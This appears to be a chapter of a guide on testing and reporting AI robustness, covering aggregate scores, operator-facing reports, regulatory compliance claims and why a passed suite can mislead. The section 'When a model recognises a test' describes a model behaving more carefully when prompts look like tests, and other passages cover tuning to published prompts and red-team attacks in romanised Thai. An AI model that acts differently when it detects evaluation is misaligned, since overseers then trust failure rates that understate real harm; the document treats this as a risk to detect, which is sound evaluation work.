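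The top score comes entirely from the fixed prompts. NIST lists eight of these for meal planning, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores come from small samples. Without the fixed-prompt branch, the top score would be 3.39. Taking the maximum lets one result based on little data determine the final score, but readers can use the tree to trace where that score came from.

The choice of summary rule can affect a score as much as the data. For the television application, the field testers' scores on five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. CoRIx takes their median, 5.00, which leads to a top-level score of 4.29. If it used their mean, 3.33, the top-level score would be 3.55.

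Taking the maximum at the top also does not stop averaging lower down from hiding a high score. The travel application has a top score of 2.88, which Greenberg and colleagues describe as indicating low risk. Yet in field testing, annotators gave it 7.41 for superfluous information. That score is averaged with six lower ones, so it is visible only in the lower branches.

The tree form makes it possible to compare two systems without choosing weights. For trees with the same structure and rules, Greenberg and colleagues rank one tree no higher than another only if this holds at every node:

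T₁ ≤ T₂ if Fₖ(T₁) ≤ Fₖ(T₂) for every node k.

Here, T₁ and T₂ are the trees, and Fₖ is the score at node k. This is called a partial ordering because it leaves some pairs unranked. It leaves the two fraud models unranked because A is better on three tests and B on the fourth. That is accurate, but it does not settle which model the bank should use.

CoRIx is not ready for such decisions. It does not yet include a measure of uncertainty, and NIST says that comparisons between the example applications are not meaningful because both the application and the task differ. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification. NIST plans to work on uncertainty and on weights for different indicators.

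### Whether to have a single score

The main argument for a single score is that people have to make decisions. A bank manager deciding whether to release a model, for example, may not have time to read 400 results. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson of MLCommons says AILuminate's grades are meant to be something "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". A single score also makes it easy to notice when this month's version does worse than last month's. garak's developers designed their score for such comparisons but warn against using it in place of the full results.

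A formula also makes an inconvenient failure harder to dismiss, provided the bank agrees on the weights before seeing the results. In an informal reading, someone who wants to release the model can always find reasons to explain the failure away.

However, a score hides where a model fails, which engineers need to know to repair it. It also lets strengths offset unrelated weaknesses. For example, handling misspelt city names well can raise a model's score, but it does not reduce the losses from manipulated amounts. Separately, readers may misunderstand a score, and the detectors behind it make errors.

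Greenberg and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes distorted when people optimise for it. For example, the developers of model A could raise its accuracy to 100% on the three tests where it already does well. Its average would rise from 87.8% to 90%, but fraudsters who manipulate amounts would succeed as often as before. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that trees may reduce this temptation by making each part visible, but they did not test this in their pilot.

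The bank can reach a clear yes-or-no decision without a single score by setting a separate limit for each important test and releasing a model only if it meets them all. A good result on one test then cannot make up for a failure on another. Each test needs enough data, because every additional limit is another chance for a sound model to fail by bad luck. If the bank requires at least 75% accuracy on manipulated amounts, it will reject model A, which scores 60%, however high its average, and the engineers will know which weakness to work on.

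## Reports for operators without technical training

The person who decides whether the bank uses its fraud model may be a head of payments who has never trained a model. She can release the model, restrict it to some payments, send it back for repair or ask for more tests. She needs different information from the report for each decision.

| Decision | What the report has to provide |
|---|---|
| Release | The limits the bank set in advance, the results against them, and a list of the tests that did not run |
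| Restrict | A description of the affected payments that the live system can recognise, and how many there are |
| Repair | Examples of the failures, a likely cause, and the test to run again afterwards |
| More tests | Which results have too little data behind them, and how much more data would be enough |

The list of tests that did not run matters because RIME runs no fairness tests by default, and a reader could easily take a report without fairness failures to mean that the model treated all groups equally.

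A restriction is practical only if someone has time to handle the affected payments. In the earlier example, the model was 60% accurate on payments that were both mobile and foreign, which made up 200 of 10,000. If the bank receives 10,000 payments a day and an employee needs three minutes to check one, checking those 200 takes ten hours. The head of payments can work out from these figures, but not from "fail, medium severity", that she can assign two people to the checks and release the model for everything else.

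### Turning a test result into a sentence

Suppose the rows in Robust Intelligence's earlier device-type example are the bank's payments and the model is looking for fraud. For payments with no device type, the technical result is 97.9% accuracy and a pass, although the model caught only three of 163 frauds.

A version the head of payments can act on might read: "The model caught three of the 163 fraudulent test payments that had no device type. If live payments are similar, it will probably miss at least 94 of every 100 such frauds. Three-quarters of all payments have no device type, which is too many for staff to check by hand. We recommend fixing the model before release."

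The figure of 94 comes from the 95% confidence interval for the share of frauds caught, which runs from about 0.4% to 5.3%. The words "if live payments are similar" are there because next month's fraudsters may behave differently, which the interval doesn't account for. The third sentence rules out one of her options because the test data contained 7,549 such payments out of 10,000, and checking that many at three minutes each would take about 377 hours.

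Other results need the opposite treatment because they look more certain than they are. When RIME tested the unfamiliar operating systems, it reported an impact of 0 out of 10. A plain-language report could say, "We found no sign that unfamiliar operating systems cause errors. But we tried at most 100 altered payments, so they could still cause errors in up to 3 of every 100." If the head of payments wants to rule out an error rate above 1 in 100, the engine needs to try about 300 altered payments and find no new errors.

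Percentages also cause trouble when the reader doesn't know what they are percentages of. Suppose again that 1% of payments are fraudulent, and that the model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly holds 1% of genuine payments.

| | Payments | Held by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 80 |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 179 |

More than half of the held payments are genuine, but a reader could take "a false positive rate of 1%" to mean that only one in 100 is. The report could instead give the expected daily counts, which are about 180 held payments, including about 100 from honest customers, and about 20 missed frauds. The reader can use those counts to decide how many people should answer the phones.

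### How four reports are laid out

Reports from existing tools differ in what they show first and how much evidence they give for it. RIME, TextFlint and garak test a model that the user chooses, whereas RiskRubric publishes grades for well-known language models. Sima (2025) presents RiskRubric in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* as a scorecard for security managers who have to approve models. Sima chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety initiative.

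| | RIME | TextFlint | garak | RiskRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Web page | PDF or LaTeX document | Interactive web page | One-page report card |
| Overview | Summary tests | Radar chart of language abilities | Results grouped by type of risk | Letter grade from A to F |
| Detail | Severity, thresholds and failing rows | A bar for each alteration of the text | Probes in order of failure rate | Grades on six "pillars" |

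RIME's sample report opens with five summary tests, and clicking on one shows its details. This order suits a manager, who can start with the broad questions.

The explanations are less helpful. Robust Intelligence gives each test a description and a reason why it matters, but at least 17 tests, including recall and precision, share the same reason: performance may fall in production because of distribution shift or a change in p(y|x). Few heads of payments will know that p(y|x) means the probability of a label y given an input x. They also can't learn from this reason that poor recall lets frauds through, or that poor precision means many of the held payments belong to honest customers.

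Robust Intelligence confusingly defines the confidence of a prediction as the distance between its probability and 1. By that definition, a prediction with a probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.1, so the model's most certain predictions have the lowest confidence.

The entry on calibration is much better. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the payments it scores at 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. Robust Intelligence explains that if calibration changes, the threshold for acting on a score may have to change too. The bank holds payments that score above 0.8, so a change in calibration is a reason to review that threshold.

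TextFlint's charts are for people who build language software. Gui and colleagues sort the results by vocabulary, grammar and meaning, so a manager in a complaints department would still have to ask which complaints the model gets wrong. TextFlint is more helpful for deciding on repairs, because it also generates altered training examples that target the weaknesses it finds. Engineers who train a model on these examples should also test it on other kinds of alteration, because better results on the same kinds may only show that the model has got used to them.

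The radar chart has a weakness of its own. It plots each score along a separate axis from the centre and joins the points, and a reader's eye is drawn to the size of the resulting shape. With four axes, the area is

(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₁) / 2,

where r₁ to r₄ are the scores in order around the chart. Suppose a model scores 100 on two abilities and 20 on the other two. If the two high scores are next to each other, the area is 7,200. If they are on opposite sides, it is 4,000. The same model looks almost twice as good in one chart as in the other, depending only on the order of the axes. TextFlint's bar chart, which shows the result for each alteration separately, doesn't have this problem.

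Derczynski and colleagues want garak to help non-experts assess a model quickly. Its web report lists the probes with the highest failure rates first, so readers don't have to search for bad results. However, as with Lakera's severity ratings, a high rate need not mean serious harm. For the bank's chatbot, the probe for invented software packages might come first, although customers don't ask a bank for programming help. Someone who knows the business has to reorder the list or add a note.

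### What is behind a letter grade

RiskRubric's report card is the easiest of the four to read. When it launched in August 2025, it covered more than 40 models, with monthly updates. Its six pillars are transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. According to Sima, each model had to answer more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts.

"Reliability" and "transparency" have narrower meanings on RiskRubric's card than in ordinary speech. To grade reliability, RiskRubric repeats prompts and measures how much the answers vary. A chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong phone number would score perfectly on this measure. The transparency grade depends on what the developer has published about the model's data, training and licence, so a developer can improve it by writing better documentation, without changing the model.

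The number of adversarial prompts also limits what a good grade can show. If a suite splits 200 prompts equally between security, privacy and safety, each gets about 67. A model that resists all 67 could still fail on up to 4% of similar prompts, which would be serious for a chatbot with thousands of customers a day.

According to Sima, the grades let security managers choose models without running costly tests of their own. Relying on the grades is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but they cover only the language model. A bank that chose a model with an A for privacy would still have to check whether its complete chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another.

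Sima also describes the cards as "audit-ready evidence", though it had yet to release the detailed test logs at launch. An auditor with only the card could see that a model got a B for security but could not check which attacks it had resisted. RIME's reports give more detail, listing the rows that fail its tests for abnormal inputs, and garak keeps every prompt and response.

Including more evidence in a report makes it harder to keep data confidential. Robust Intelligence states that its metrics do not reveal the underlying data, but the lists of failing rows contain actual records, and tests on text and images can include samples of the originals. If the bank tests its complaints model, the report may quote customers' letters. If the user chooses, garak can also upload the failures it finds to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public archive. The bank should decide who may see each part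 of a report before sending it to anyone outside.

### Model cards

A model card is a short, standardised document that describes what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Robust Intelligence's software generates these cards from the results of its stress tests, including those on bias and fairness, for use inside and outside the company.

Gui and colleagues complain that documentation usually contains little about a model's performance, intended uses and potential pitfalls. An engine can fill in much of the performance information, but it can fill in the intended uses only if somebody has written them down. Nobody can tell from a file of payments whether the bank will use the scores to hold payments for an hour or to close accounts.

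That difference can change the verdict. Holding 99 genuine payments a day and releasing them after a phone call would annoy the bank's customers, but closing 99 honest customers' accounts a day would be a disaster for the bank, even though the model's accuracy is the same in both cases. So the head of payments should check the intended use on the card before she looks at any score, because a card produced for one use of the model may not be valid for another.

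Automatic cards update their figures without anyone having to remember, but the text written by people can become outdated. If the engineers retrain the model in March and the section on pitfalls still describes January's version, readers may not notice, because the whole page carries one date. Separate dates for the measurements and the text would make the mismatch visible.

### Testing a report on its readers

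The makers of these tools offer little evidence that readers understand the results. Gui and colleagues say they believe a clear report "will inspire users". They asked people to rate the altered texts for grammar and plausibility, but those ratings measure the quality of the tests, not of the charts. Sima promises "immediate clarity" but cites no test with readers.

The bank can run a small test of its reports itself. Its engineers take a model with a known fault, such as missed frauds on payments with no device type, and generate the usual report. They then ask people who make release decisions which payments are affected, how certain the result is, and what they would do. They should also include a report on a sound model, because a reader who rejects every model will also reject the faulty one.

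A tidy report may also lead readers to trust it too much. To check, the engineers can plant a contradiction, such as an overall pass on the first page and a skipped fairness test on the third. If most readers approve the model without mentioning the skipped test, the report should show it on the first page. To compare two layouts, the bank can assign readers to them at random, so that the more experienced ones don't all get the same version.

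Such a test reveals only large problems. If ten readers all answer correctly, up to 26% of similar readers could still get it wrong. But if six of the ten would release a model that misses nearly all the fraud in three-quarters of its payments, the bank has enough evidence to rewrite the report.

### Claims of compliance with the EU AI Act

Operators also use test reports to show regulators that they have met their obligations. Robust Intelligence's *RIME model testing* encourages this by listing, for several categories of test, requirements from the EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and US bank supervisors, with claims about how the product meets them. It claims that the full suite "fulfills this all-encompassing risk management system requirement" in the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

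The wording seems to predate the final Act, since it describes what the Act "proposes". The EU published the final version in July 2024, in which Article 9 covers risk management and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The claim is too strong even by the company's own summary of the requirement, under which a risk management system has to identify known and foreseeable risks, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and include measures to manage them. Suppose the bank has a second model that scores loan applications, and it is less accurate for self-employed people. A suite can detect this if the data record who is self-employed. It will not detect that rejected applicants have no way to correct an outdated record, because that fault is in the bank's procedures. The bank would also still have to decide whether to repair the model, have staff review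 these applications or stop using the model.

Robust Intelligence had a separate product, AI Firewall, that could block or alter unusual inputs and might count as one such measure. The test suite only provides evidence on which someone could base a measure. The suite comes closer to the subject of Article 15, because it measures accuracy and robustness directly, but someone still has to judge whether 93% accuracy is good enough for loan decisions.

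Other claims in the same document are even weaker. The Act requires human oversight, and Robust Intelligence says its platform allows for this with a user-friendly interface and notifications. An alert about a failed test may help an engineer, but it doesn't give a loan officer the time or authority to overrule a wrong decision. The FDA asks for tests that demonstrate a device's performance under clinically relevant conditions, and Robust Intelligence responds that its test suite is reproducible. But a test on unrealistic images can be reproducible without showing how the device performs on a hospital's patients.

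### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the core requirements. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The bank's loan model therefore falls under the earlier date, but the bank's lawyers would have to establish whether the fraud model counts as high-risk.

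One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). These harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to spell out what a law requires in practice. If a provider follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding part of the law.

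By October 2026 they had completed one.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Adopted in July 2026, in effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project start listed as 4 August 2026 |

The dates for the first standard come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The dates for the others come from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

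The finished standard covers how a provider organises its work, not how well its model must perform. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. Following it gives no presumption about risk management or robustness. Under the European Commission's request for the standards, the presumption extends only as far as the cited standards cover the requirements.

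Publishing a standard isn't enough either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and only then submits it for citation. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

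No European standard on robustness has been cited yet, so no vendor can show that its suite follows one. A bank can still use the suite to prepare for December 2027. It should keep the raw results as well as the verdicts so that, if the final standards require other measures or stricter limits, the engineers can recalculate some verdicts without repeating the tests.

### US bank guidance since April 2026

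Robust Intelligence also claims that its suite "helps fulfill" SR 11-7, which it calls the key regulation for US banks. This was guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. The claim is more modest than the one about the EU, and the suite fits SR 11-7 better. As Robust Intelligence quotes it, SR 11-7 asked banks to check a model's accuracy, study its behaviour over a range of inputs and identify situations where it performs poorly, and a robustness suite does much of this.

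The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other regulators and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

*Model Risk Management* (2026) is guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that doesn't follow it will not face supervisory criticism for that, so a claim of "compliance" with it in a report means little. The guidance covers model testing, validation and monitoring, including for products that a bank buys from vendors. The OCC stresses that a practice that works for one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks.

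The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, a description that fits the bank's fraud model well. It excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing, so it does not apply to the bank's chatbot. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems.

Software alone cannot provide the independent validation described in SR 11-7, although Robust Intelligence says its compliance tests do. The old guidance called for validation by people who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. An engine can run the same tests whoever starts it, but a person chooses the thresholds, decides which tests to switch on and interprets the failures. If the engineer who built the fraud model does all three, the validation isn't independent.

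The bank would do better to record what it did: "On 3 March we tested version 12 of the fraud model on February's labelled payments. The fairness tests did not run. A colleague who did not help build the model reviewed the results and limited the model's use to domestic payments." An examiner can check each statement against the logs.

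## What a passed suite shows

Suppose the bank's fraud model passes every test in the suite, and the head of payments concludes that it is robust enough to use. Her conclusion needs four premises besides the test results:

1. The suite's axes of vulnerability cover the failures that matter to this bank.
2. Each test measures the axis it is meant to measure.
3. The test conditions resemble the conditions in which the bank will use the model.
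4. Neither the model nor the people who use it will change in ways that matter.

If one premise is false, the model may still be robust, but passing the suite is no longer good evidence that it is. Even if each premise had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%.

### Failures that are not on the list

A pass rate covers only the tests in the suite. A model that passes all 100 tests scores 100%, however many kinds of failure the suite leaves out. A longer suite catches more failures, but its length doesn't show how many remain.

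Some failures lie outside the model. Derczynski and colleagues note that garak does not deal with weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls. The bank's chatbot could pass every probe even if a fault in the login page let one customer read another's conversations.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in ten benchmarks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts, and recorded how strongly the benchmark questions activated each one. English football was among the best-covered subjects, but the ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, including some related to law and to how an assistant discusses its own instructions.

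These benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and social bias, so the figure does not describe a robustness suite. A missing concept is also not necessarily a fault, since most concepts are irrelevant to any one benchmark. The method can find only gaps that correspond to a concept in the autoencoder's dictionary, so it is also limited to a list.

One reply is that the bank needs to list only the failures that would do serious harm in its own business, and people who know the business can name many of them. In Thailand, for example, the security company Vulcan tested Jingjai, an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for staff at the technology arm of KASIKORNBANK. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, Vulcan added three local risks to eight from its standard list. The assistant handled two of them well, insults to the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia.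 On the third, it showed bias against people from rural areas compared with people from Bangkok. The standard list would probably have missed this bias. The account comes from Vulcan, which sells such tests, but the bias is a specific finding that the bank could check.

### New tests from incidents and open-ended search

Incidents supply tests that nobody thought of in advance. Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot that she has lost her card and mentions in passing that she also has an account elsewhere. The chatbot gives her the other bank's phone number. The engineers can turn her complaint into a test:

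1. They repeat the conversation and cut it down to the fewest messages that still cause the error.
2. They write variations with other banks and other requests.
3. They check that the new tests fail on the current version.
4. They repair the chatbot, run the tests again and keep them in the suite.

To add a new attack to garak, users only need to write a new probe, a piece of Python code they can share. But tests based on incident reports cover only failures somebody noticed. If a customer never notices a fraudulent payment of 4 euros, the bank has no report to turn into a test.

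Open-ended search can find failures before customers do. At Singapore's Changi Airport, the company Guardrails AI generated about 100 conversations per topic to test AskMax, a chatbot for travellers. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that the testers saw recurring patterns in the results and changed their priorities halfway through, which a fixed suite would not have allowed.

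Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure in the bank's chatbot, a second team finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so its 10 are probably about half of all the failures there are:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

The teams found 16 failures between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. Running a fixed suite twice cannot provide even this estimate, because both runs use the same tests.

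### A low failure rate for the wrong reason

The second premise is false if a test measures something other than its axis. Detectors can misjudge responses, as the comparison of four scanners showed, but a test can be misleading even if its detector is always right.

Jingjai's users write in English, in Thai, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai spelt with Latin letters. Vulcan combined 11 risks, 29 attack techniques and these four formats into 1,276 test cases. Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often than attacks in the other formats. Vulcan found that this was because the assistant had not understood the text well enough to do what the attacker wanted.

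The attack success rate in such a test is a product:

success rate = share of attacks understood × success rate on those understood.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant understands 95% of attacks in ordinary Thai and gives in to 10% of those, so the attack success rate is 9.5%. It understands only 40% of attacks in romanised Thai and gives in to 20% of those, for a rate of 8%. Romanised Thai looks safer, even though the assistant gives in twice as often to the attacks it understands. If the developers then install a model that understands 95% of attacks in both formats but gives in to the same share of them, the success rate in romanised Thai will rise to 19%.

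Testers can measure how much an assistant understands in each format by asking it harmless questions with known answers. Vulcan first ran a language check to confirm basic proficiency, but that isn't enough, because an assistant with basic proficiency can still fail to understand most of an unusual request.

Failures of language and culture are also easy to confuse. If a chatbot gives an offensive answer in Malay, a test of both at once cannot show whether it misjudged the custom or misread the question. In *Redefining AI safety* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Professor Lam recommends first testing whether answers are culturally acceptable in a familiar language, and only then testing other languages.

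The name of a measure can hide the same kind of problem. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes two meanings of "faithfulness", a common measure for chatbots that answer from documents. One requires the documents to support the answer, while the other only requires that they don't contradict it. If the bank's chatbot says a branch opens on Saturdays and the documents don't mention Saturdays, the answer fails the first test and passes the second. Measures of summary quality can also mislead, because they may give every fact the same weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report that gets everything right except the number of polyps could score well but be useless to the doctor.

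Testers can reduce these risks by checking intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up examinations. The testing firm SoftServe first compared the final output with a medical expert's answers. It then added two checks. One compared the facts the model extracted with the correct facts. The other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the model's recommendation. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the model applied the guidelines incorrectly. Both extra checks used ordinary program code, so they did not depend on another language model's judgement.

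A test also needs enough cases to find what it looks for. In a guest article in the same report, Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure with a rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The formula for missed faults gives a different answer. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A bank that relied on the smaller figure would miss the failure more than one time in three.

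### Artificial and natural changes to images

The third premise is that test conditions resemble use. Engines mostly test models on artificial changes, because these are easy to produce and exact, while operators face natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classifiers that are more robust to artificial changes are also more robust to natural ones. They evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unaltered pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

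More accurate models tend to do better on everything, so the researchers had to separate robustness from accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed data. They fitted a curve β to 78 models without special training for robustness, which gives the acc₂ that one would expect from a model's acc₁. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

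ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually score 68% on new photographs, and models with 90% usually score 78%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of +7 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −2 points, although it classifies more of the new photographs correctly.

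On ImageNetV2, robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. The corruption score therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness between models. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6% to 7.5%.

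The correlation may be weak partly because there was little variation for any artificial test to predict. The standard models lay almost exactly on the curve for ImageNetV2, and few others rose far above it. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many kinds of damage. Some single kinds, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average did, though none did so consistently.

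The result also depends on the type of natural change. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks did better on neighbouring frames of a video than their baseline accuracy predicted, by 6.7 points on average in one dataset. But the training had lowered their baseline accuracy. For one common network design, accuracy on the hardest frames was still 8.5 points lower with the training than without it.

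Taori and colleagues discuss two related studies published at about the same time as theirs. In one, Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models and reached similar conclusions. In the other, Hendrycks and colleagues found an exception. Training on artificially altered pictures did help on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. Taori and colleagues analysed these models and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for one such method. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and had higher plain accuracy than its counterpart without adversarial training. Training on artificial changes can therefore prepare a model for some natural ones, but an operator needs natural data to tell which.

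The 2020 figures are for classifiers of that time. A good score on the old artificial tests may mean even less now, because newer models have often trained on similar images, as Li and colleagues argued when they built LAION-C.

An artificial test is most convincing when it copies a known fault exactly. If a faulty terminal drops the shop type, the engine can delete it too. The test should also use the kind of payments the fault affects. When the faulty terminals are mostly in street markets, the bank should delete the shop type from market payments, because a random sample might be mostly supermarket purchases that are easy for the model.

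### Testing a copy of the system

Operators often have good reasons to keep testers away from the live system. The Singaporean bank UOB had its internal chatbot tested through a mock-up, with prompts agreed in advance, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025). This protected confidential data and avoided disrupting staff using the real chatbot. But results from such a test may not apply to the live system, because staff can ask questions the agreed prompts don't cover, and the mock-up may lack a filter or data source that the real system has.

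Guardrails AI tested a close copy of Changi Airport's live chatbot, with the same configuration and a snapshot of its documents. The copy matched the chatbot on the day of the snapshot, but the live documents can change afterwards. If the airport moves a check-in counter and somebody updates only one of two documents that mention it, the live chatbot may contradict itself in a way that the tested copy could not.

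Testing only the language model resembles real use even less. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that standard benchmark results rarely carry over directly to a deployed system.

The bank can check whether the copy resembles the live system by running a sample of recent real questions through the copy and comparing its answers with the live system's. If the copy gives different advice on 10% of the questions, but the live system's own advice changes on only 2% when it is asked twice, the copy is not a good stand-in.

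### Tuning a model to known tests

The fourth premise is that nothing important changes after the test. Hosted models can change under the same name, and customers and fraudsters change their habits. The suite can also cause changes, because developers can use its results to decide what to fix.

Suppose the bank's chatbot fails on 40 of 200 published prompts. The engineers train it on those 40 until it passes all 200. They then write 200 new prompts of the same kinds, and it fails on 30. Nobody has cheated, but the failure rate on the published prompts is now 0%, while the rate for prompts of these kinds has fallen only from 20% to about 15%. Derczynski and colleagues describe developers who try to score well against known vulnerabilities without checking whether the repair also works on new ones.

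Tests built from old failures can become easy even without tuning. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a language test whose creators selected questions that existing models got wrong. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified, showed a similar pattern. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Because one model's failures are a poor guide to the next model's, the tests the bank keeps from past incidents can show that old faults have not returned but give little sign of new ones.

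The usual remedy is to keep some prompts secret and compare results on the secret and published sets. A large gap suggests that the model was tuned to the published prompts. But an operator who can't see a test can't check whether it measures what it is supposed to, and some testing firms in Singapore were reluctant to publish their methods. The bank could ask an independent reviewer to inspect the secret prompts, or write secret prompts of its own.

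Attackers who adapt to a system's replies generally succeed more often than fixed prompts do, so a pass on fixed prompts is better evidence of how the system will behave with an ordinary customer than with a determined attacker.

### When a model recognises a test

Besides being changed by tuning before a test, a model might behave differently during the test because the prompts reveal that it is one. Test prompts often contain clues, such as an account number of 12345678, a customer with no past transactions, or a request far blunter than a real fraudster would write. If the model's training included many test-like prompts with a refusal as the right answer, it could learn, without any intention to deceive, to be more careful whenever a prompt looks like a test.

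Suppose the model fails on a share u of requests that it does not recognise as tests and a share v of those it does. If it recognises a share r of the test prompts, then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × u + r × v.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts that don't look like tests (u) and 1% of prompts that do (v), and 80% of the suite's prompts look like tests (r). The suite's reported failure rate is then 2.8%. Real customers' requests rarely look like tests, so the failure rate in use is close to 10%. Running 100,000 prompts of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around 2.8%.

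To check whether a model fails less often when it recognizes a test, testers can use the same paired design that isolates other weaknesses. They take a realistic request, add clues that it is a test, and compare the failure rates with and without the clues. If the clues make no difference, recognition is less likely to explain a good result. But testers can vary only the clues they have thought of, and a model may pick up others, such as the prompt writer's style.

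A better source is past conversations, with personal details replaced by equally plausible ones. The bank can also have people read a sample of live conversations and compare the failure rate with the suite's rate on similar requests. This works well for everyday mistakes, but attacks are rarer in live traffic, so the sample may contain too few to compare.

### People who come to rely on the system

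A system can become less safe in use while the model and its test results stay the same. Suppose a chatbot drafts replies for the bank's staff, and 5 drafts in 100 contain a serious error. If staff catch 80% of these, 1 reply in 100 reaches a customer with a serious error. If a good test report leads them to read less carefully and they catch only 40%, the number rises to 3.

This matters because many organisations rely on human checks. In Singapore's pilot, 12 of the 17 applications had a person in the loop. The bank can also test its staff's checks by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to their queue and recording how many they catch.

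### Outside testers in Singapore

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside firms to test their applications. The technical testing took place in March and April (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 2025). About half of the participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the US, Germany and Taiwan. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Five served the public, and the others served staff.

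The organisations themselves chose which risks to test. Fifteen had their application tested for inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent answers, nine for harmful content and nine for breaches of rules specific to their business. Only three tested security. Some left out risks they considered a high priority because the pilot was short. The testers used ready-made benchmarks in just five cases, mainly for general risks such as toxic content, and otherwise relied on data made for the application.

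Finding those data was the most common difficulty.

| Difficulty | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating relevant test data | 13 |
| Access to the application, or its speed | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security | 5 |
| Too little visibility of intermediate steps | 4 |
| Access to experts in the subject | 4 |
| Getting the same result twice | 3 |

Deciding what to test left little time for running tests. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

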